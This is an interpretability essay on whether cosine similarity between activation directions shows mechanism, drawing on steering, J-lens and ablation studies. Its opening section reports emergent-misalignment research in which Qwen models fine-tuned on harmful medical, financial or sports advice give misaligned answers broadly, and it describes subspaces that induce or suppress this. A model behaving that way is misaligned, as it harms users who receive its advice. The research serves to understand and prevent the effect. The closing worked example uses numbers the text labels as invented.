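Similar directions seem to go with similar effects in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on harmful data from one narrow domain makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. All three started from the same weights, so their activation spaces are comparable. They shared a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with an empirical null of 0.11. Training on one domain also shifted the model's preference for misaligned answers in another.

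The paper then tested interventions on a small subspace extracted from the original model before fine-tuning. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. These results are much stronger evidence of the subspace's causal role than a high cosine would be, but removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and all the evidence comes from one model.

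The effect depended on where the intervention was made. When the paper removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. A direction's angle with other directions can't be used to predict this kind of difference, because the direction was the same in both experiments.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, describe an earlier study by Soligo and colleagues that found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. To test transfer between particular parts of the model, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and found three attention heads that ranked among the top five in every version. They then replaced these heads' outputs in one version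 with those from another and measured the model's preference for a misaligned reply over an aligned one.

The transferred outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads, relative to using the original model's outputs. Transfer was asymmetric, with outputs from the medical version recovering 59% of the effect in the financial version and outputs from the financial version recovering 110% in the medical version. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it cannot capture this difference. The asymmetry needs confirmation, because Haseeb and Tahir tested it on only nine pairs of replies, all written by the medical version.

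### Large steering steps

The bound on effects applies to small steps. For larger ones, the next term of the expansion can matter:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha\, g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v.$$

Here $o$ is the output, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The last two terms are equal in size when $\alpha = 2\,|g \cdot v| / |v^\top H v|$. If a direction has a small cosine with the gradient, $g \cdot v$ is small but $v^\top H v$ may not be, so the first-order prediction fails at a lower strength. The 800 vectors for writing code would be especially prone to this failure.

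Normalisation alone produces such an effect. Suppose $v$ is perpendicular to an activation of length $L$. Adding $\alpha v$ and then normalising multiplies the original activation's components by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2/L^2}}$$

compared with normalising it without steering. For $\alpha = 0.1L$, they shrink by only 0.5%. For $\alpha = L$, they shrink by 29%, so every score that depends only on the original activation falls by 29% too, even if its reading direction is perpendicular to $v$. Adding $-\alpha v$ has exactly the same effect on these scores. Two steering vectors with a cosine of −1 can therefore have the same effect, because both drown out the rest of the activation.

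Venkatesh and Kurapath consider the nonlinear part of the response negligible for steering strengths up to 3, because steering with and without an orthogonal addition gave similar trait scores throughout that range. But similar scores don't show that the response was linear, because both versions contained the same steering vector and their scores could have curved or levelled off together.

A first-order ranking can fail over many steps of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* computes the gradient of the preference for misaligned answers with respect to the model's weights, and compares it with the direction of the first training step. The cosine was 0.019 for training on insecure code and 0.023 for training on harmless chat. For the complete weight changes of the three models that had become misaligned, the cosine was five to seven times smaller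 than for the first step on insecure code. Judged by these cosines, the misaligned models should have changed least for their amount of training. The gradient at the start of training doesn't account for how the gradient changes as the weights move.

The first step still helped predict differences between prompts. The paper found correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between the predicted and actual change in preference for misaligned answers, even after 375 steps. However, most of this correlation reflects how easily the preference shifts on each prompt, whatever the training data.

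Running the model at both $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ helps to separate these effects. Half the difference between the two outputs contains the first-order term and cancels anything that is the same for both signs:

$$\frac{o(h + \alpha v) - o(h - \alpha v)}{2} \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v.$$

The average of the outputs at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, minus the output without steering, gives the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign, such as the shrinkage from normalisation. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the difference between the two signs, so a vector that only disrupted the model, equally for both signs, would have scored zero. If this difference also doubles when $\alpha$ doubles, the first-order bound is a reasonable guide to the effect of a nearby direction. If it doesn't, the comparison between two directions can change with steering strength, as it did when Pinto compared chat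 and agent settings. The only reliable way to compare their effects is then to measure both at several strengths.

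## Can geometry establish a mechanism?

Steering experiments measure what happens when someone pushes a model's activations along a direction, but a mechanistic explanation has to describe how the model itself uses that direction. It has to identify which components write the quantity the direction represents, which components read it, and what happens when its value changes. Cosine similarities provide none of this information because they only compare the directions with one another.

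Neel Nanda describes a mechanism of this kind in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model first combines "Jordan" with the preceding "Michael". MLPs then use the combination as a key to look up facts, and write "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts into the activation. The model retrieves the relevant fact at a later token. The cosine similarity between the "basketball" and "Chicago" directions gives no information about any of these steps.

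Nanda separates techniques that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also does not settle what causes a concept to appear in the lens. But it compares J-lens vectors with the model's weights and intervenes on those vectors, so it shows what weight comparisons and interventions each add to geometric evidence.

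### Equal angles, different weights

An attention head copies information from one token position to another. If the source activation contains a vector $v$, the head adds a multiple of $W_{OV}v$ at the destination, where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. Gurnee and colleagues gave each head two scores for a given set of unit directions:

- Gain is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over the set, divided by the same average for random directions.
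- Label preservation measures whether the head keeps the directions distinct. For each $v_i$, they ranked the cosine between $W_{OV}v_i$ and $v_i$ among the cosines between $W_{OV}v_i$ and every $v_j$ in the set. They compared the result with that for random directions, so a head that copies everything scores zero.

They computed both scores for the J-lens vectors and for a copy in which all the vectors had undergone the same random rotation, which preserves every length and pairwise cosine. For each set, they ranked the heads in the middle layers on both scores and selected the top 1% by the worse of each head's two ranks. Because they selected heads separately for each set, the selection did not favor the original vectors. The heads selected for the original vectors still scored clearly higher on both measures.

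An attention head can treat two pairs of directions differently even when both pairs have the same cosine similarity. For example, the vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.6, and a head with $W_{OV} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 0)$ copies both unchanged. Rotating them can give $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$, which also have a cosine of 0.6, but the same head maps the first to zero and the second to $(0, 0.8, 0)$.

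One control applies the same rotation to every vector in a set but leaves the model's weights fixed. Rotating the whole model, including its weights, would not change what it computes, but rotating only the vectors changes how they relate to the weights. The rotation preserves every statistic computed from within-set dot products, including the set's clusters, its effective dimension and its CKA with another set. These statistics therefore cannot show that attention heads relay the set, because that depends on how the vectors relate to the weights.

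A high score computed from weights is still only a prediction about what a head does. To test this prediction, Gurnee and colleagues set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and checked how many of the lens's top 25 tokens remained in the top 25. At the most affected layers, 67% remained, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

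They also repeated an experiment in which they inject a concept into the model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Disabling the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads caused no drop. The random heads match the selected ones in number and layer but not in how strongly they write. The best heads for the rotated copy would be a stricter control, because the same procedure also selects them for high gain.

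### Neurons that read and write

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly MLPs respond to J-lens vectors. They fed a unit vector $v$ to the next layer's MLP and calculated its gain by comparing the length of the output with the median for random directions. J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 in early layers and about 10 in the middle layers. The directions that individual neurons write had a gain near 1 throughout.

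They regard the measure as a useful first approximation, but caution in a footnote that the true gain may depend on what else the activation contains. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, adding $(1, 0)$ to an activation of $(0, 1)$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Given $(1, 0)$ alone, the neuron outputs 0, which would suggest that this direction has no effect.

Cosines between a direction and individual neurons' weights can suggest which neurons read or write that direction, but they are noisy, as an appendix to the paper explains. The residual stream holds many more feature directions than it has dimensions, so a neuron's weights inevitably have sizeable cosines with unrelated features.

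One of the appendix's remedies considers only each neuron's closest match. Gurnee and colleagues sorted sparse-autoencoder features by how sharply the lens ties each feature's decoder vector to a few tokens, then drew six equal-sized groups. If the ranking made no difference, each group would contain the closest match for one neuron in six. In the early part of the middle block, the group most sharply tied to a few tokens contained the closest match for up to 42% of neurons' input weights, and the least sharply tied group for 6%. The groups came in the same order for output weights, but the imbalance peaked in later layers. This suggests that many neurons read such directions soon after they form, while writing to them is most common closer to the output.

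The other remedy, which sums the squares of only those cosines above the 99.9th percentile for random directions, gave similar results. Both analyses measure cosines between a direction and the weights that might use it, which comes much closer to showing a mechanism than a cosine between two concepts does. However, they don't identify particular connections, and a group of features could have more matches just because it lies in dimensions that most neurons weight heavily.

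### A small component with most of the effect

The J-space is the set of all weighted sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. A vector's J-space component is its closest approximation in that set. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to 25 or less.

Each concept vector is the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about [concept]", minus the mean activation for 100 other concepts. With $k = 16$, the J-space component contained a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance (its squared length).

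To compare the effects of the two parts, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the chosen item for another. For J-lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, the method writes the activation as

$$h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + \text{rest},$$

where the rest is perpendicular to both vectors, and exchanges the two coefficients. The change is

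$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

If the activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap leaves 1 of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". They then repeated the swap using each part of the concept vectors instead of the J-lens vectors, rescaling every change to the same size. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

| Vectors used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
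|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space components | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainders | about 93% | 5% |

The variance shares correspond to cosines with the full concept vector of about 0.25 for the J-space component and about 0.97 for the remainder. A researcher who chose the component more similar to the concept vector would choose the one that almost never works. Choosing by variance would be no better, which is consistent with the proof by Ostrow and colleagues that a direction can survive Jacobian averaging regardless of how much variance it explains.

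Rescaling makes the comparison fair per unit of length. But in the original concept vector, the J-space component is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the 59% and 5% don't measure how much each part contributes there. The test also somewhat favours J-lens vectors, because their definition is based on making the model say a word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link with verbal report follows from that definition.

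Concepts that the model uses but doesn't output provide a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each such intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the mean over all the intermediate concepts. The J-space component held 10–15% of the variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping along this component produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 60% for plain J-lens vectors. Swapping along the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%.

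A simpler explanation would be a high cosine similarity between the intermediate concept and the answer. If the vectors for France and Paris point in similar directions, swapping France for another country also partly replaces Paris, so the swap could change the answer even if the model never used France as a step. Swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should then start working at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median. Nanda considers the similarity explanation refuted, although in his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

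### Clamping

The 28% success rate for the remainder could mean that the model has a second route to the answer. Alternatively, later layers could detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space, which the model then uses to compute the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues changed the remainder as before but clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates to their values in an unmodified run. In the naming experiment, they did this at every position and layer.

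Let $r$ be the remainder at one layer, $j$ the J-space coordinate there and $m$ the same coordinate at a later layer, and suppose the output is $y$:

$$m = j + 0.5r, \qquad y = m + 0.1r.$$

Raising $r$ by 1 raises $y$ by 0.6. If $m$, the later J-space coordinate, stays fixed, $y$ rises by only 0.1, so the other 0.5 must go through $m$.

With clamping, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% on the two-step questions and from 5% to zero in the naming experiment, so most of its effect depended on the J-space. This is evidence about how the effect travels through the model. The angle between the two components could not provide it, because they are perpendicular by construction.

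The clamp closes a route, but it also keeps the original concept in the J-space at every later layer, in conflict with the new concept in the remainder. The 6% that is left shows that the remainder can rarely override the J-space. It doesn't rule out a weaker direct route that would matter if the J-space contained neither concept.

### Present but unused

A direction can be present in an activation without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. When they asked the model to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, it answered according to the new language on nearly every trial. The swap had almost no effect when they asked it to continue the passage or detect a change of language partway through, even though the language's name appeared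 in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. To continue a passage with fixed line widths, a model has to track how many characters are in a line, yet number words were absent from the lens during this task. They appeared when the model was asked for the count, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

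The role of a J-lens vector can also change with depth. In another experiment, a sentence implied a concept such as France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the concept's vector in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in the early part of the middle block barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. In these earlier layers, suppressing the word apparently depends on the vector.

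Even in a very simple network, the cosine similarity between hidden activations can change while the outputs stay the same. Suppose a network computes hidden activations $h = W_1x$ and outputs $y = W_2h$, and two inputs give the hidden activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0. Adding a third hidden unit that equals 10 for both inputs and has an output weight of zero changes the activations to $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 1, 10)$. Their cosine is now 0.99, but the outputs are unchanged. Training with a penalty on large weights would make such an unused unit less likely.

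Two networks can also compute different functions from identical hidden activations, for example if one network's output depends only on the first hidden unit and the other's only on the second. Every cosine between hidden activations is the same in both networks because the activations are identical. Similar representations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for similar function.

A feature's scale can mislead in the same way. Tripling one coordinate changes the cosines even if the next layer divides it by 3. If two features had equal variance before, the tripled one now accounts for 90% of their combined variance but has no more influence on the output. Training could produce such an imbalance if the network learns the simpler feature first and gives it larger weights.

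### What geometry is good for

Cosines are still worth computing, because they take little compute and can guide more demanding experiments. Nanda expects the J-lens, which also takes little compute, to be most useful for generating hypotheses, but to produce many false positives and miss some important things.

Geometry can also refute a claim without any intervention. A cosine well below the level that noise allows is enough to reject the claim that two datasets yield the same direction at the same layer. Such a cosine doesn't reject the weaker claim that the two directions have the same effect.

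We have some reason to expect the angles between directions to be connected to how a model uses them. Nanda argues that when many parts of a model write and read a concept, a common direction is useful, much as a common interface is useful for programs. A concept that one circuit passes to only one other doesn't need a common direction. He finds the case for a shared working memory convincing, but not every detail of the structural evidence. He suspects that some of it has other explanations or won't hold in other models.

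A cosine can sometimes predict whether an intervention will work. Gurnee and colleagues asked four questions about each of several countries, months, animals and numbers, and swapped the J-lens vectors within each category. Swaps mostly failed when the activation had a low cosine with the original concept's lens vector. Countries had the highest cosines and 42 successes in 48 trials, while number words had the lowest cosines and no successes. Much of this pattern comes from differences between categories, so it is weaker evidence that the cosine predicts which swaps will succeed within a category, such as countries.

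### What interventions can miss

The number swaps may have failed because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them within the J-space in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. An intervention that has no effect can't distinguish between these explanations.

A successful intervention may also depend on an activation that the model would never produce. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. If the activation contains 5 units of the old concept and none of the new one, the double-strength swap leaves −5 units of the old concept and 10 of the new one. The model's response to a negative amount of a concept may not resemble how it processes ordinary text.

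Nanda points out that errors in a direction matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose the activation contains 5 units of a concept along its true direction, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one. Ablating the estimated direction removes only 49% of the concept, leaving 2.55 units. Removing all of it requires subtracting 7.1 units along the estimated direction, which adds an error of 5.1 units perpendicular to the true direction, slightly larger than the original concept component.

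Exchanging one component between two inputs can create an effect that neither input has. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation distinguishes two inputs but nothing reads it, while the output equals the second coordinate, which is normally zero. The activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the output is 0 for both. Now replace the first activation's component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the second's:

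$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The output changes to −1 because the direction $(1, 1)$ combines a coordinate that carries information with one that affects the output. The model never connects these two coordinates, so the direction only appears to carry the difference between the inputs to the output. Researchers call this a subspace-patching illusion. Replacing the whole activation reveals the illusion, because the output then stays at 0.

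J-lens vectors could suffer from this problem, since a gradient picks out directions that affect the output, whether or not activations normally vary along them. The clamping results are evidence against this. If the model never wrote to these coordinates, holding them fixed would not have blocked most of the remainder's effect.

Even a clean intervention can't single out one direction if researchers measure only its effect on outputs, the problem raised in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Researchers can rule out some explanations by tracing which weights read the direction and testing what happens when they block its route.

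### Checking a cosine of 0.6

Suppose a researcher computes a model's mean activations at layer 20 on three sets of text: questions the model can't answer, hedged replies (with words such as "perhaps"), and neutral text. Subtracting the neutral mean from the other two gives an uncertainty direction and a hedging direction, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The researcher proposes that the model's internal representation of uncertainty causes it to hedge. The checks below start with the easiest, and all the numbers are invented.

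1. **State the claim as a mechanism.** Some components write uncertainty by layer 20, and later ones read it and promote hedging words. Changing the uncertainty should therefore change how often the model hedges. If the claim is only that the two directions are similar, the next two checks are enough.

2. **Correct for the baseline and for noise.** Using separate neutral texts lowers the cosine to 0.45. For unrelated directions with the same covariance, the standard deviation is 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each direction has a reliability of 0.8, which puts the corrected cosine at about 0.56. The directions are related but not identical.

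3. **Look inside the averages.** Computed separately for questions about science, history and law, the cosine stays between 0.4 and 0.5. Had it been 0.9 for one topic and 0 for another, each would need its own explanation. If an averaged Jacobian had carried either direction to this layer, the researcher would also need its context coherence.

4. **Compare the directions with the weights.** In the next few layers, the input weights of 40 neurons align with both directions above a fixed threshold. The researcher rotates the pair at random 100 times, keeping the angle between them, and never finds more than 15 such neurons. These 40 are candidates for reading both quantities. A similar search through the output weights of earlier layers gives candidates for writing uncertainty.

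5. **Change the uncertainty.** On new prompts, the researcher exchanges the activation's component along the uncertainty direction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Hedging on answerable questions rises from 10% to 35%. Exchanging the whole activation raises it to 50%, and exchanging components along random directions with the same covariance raises it to 11%. A larger effect from one component than from the whole activation would have suggested a patching illusion. Unrelated outputs should stay roughly the same.

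6. **Test whether the overlap matters.** The part of the uncertainty direction that lies along the hedging direction is just a shorter hedging vector, so showing that it causes hedging would prove little. The useful test removes this part and repeats the exchange with what is left. If hedging still rises to 33%, the model converts uncertainty into hedging in later layers, and the cosine at layer 20 has little to do with it. If hedging rises only to 12%, the overlap is doing most of the work.

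7. **Block the proposed route.** The researcher repeats the exchange from check 5 while holding the activation's hedging coordinate at its original value in later layers. Hedging falls from 35% to 14%, but stays at 34% when a random coordinate is held instead. Disabling the 40 neurons from check 4 should also reduce the effect, by more than disabling 40 others from the same layers with equally large outputs. If it doesn't, the route may be real, but the researcher hasn't yet found the components that read it.
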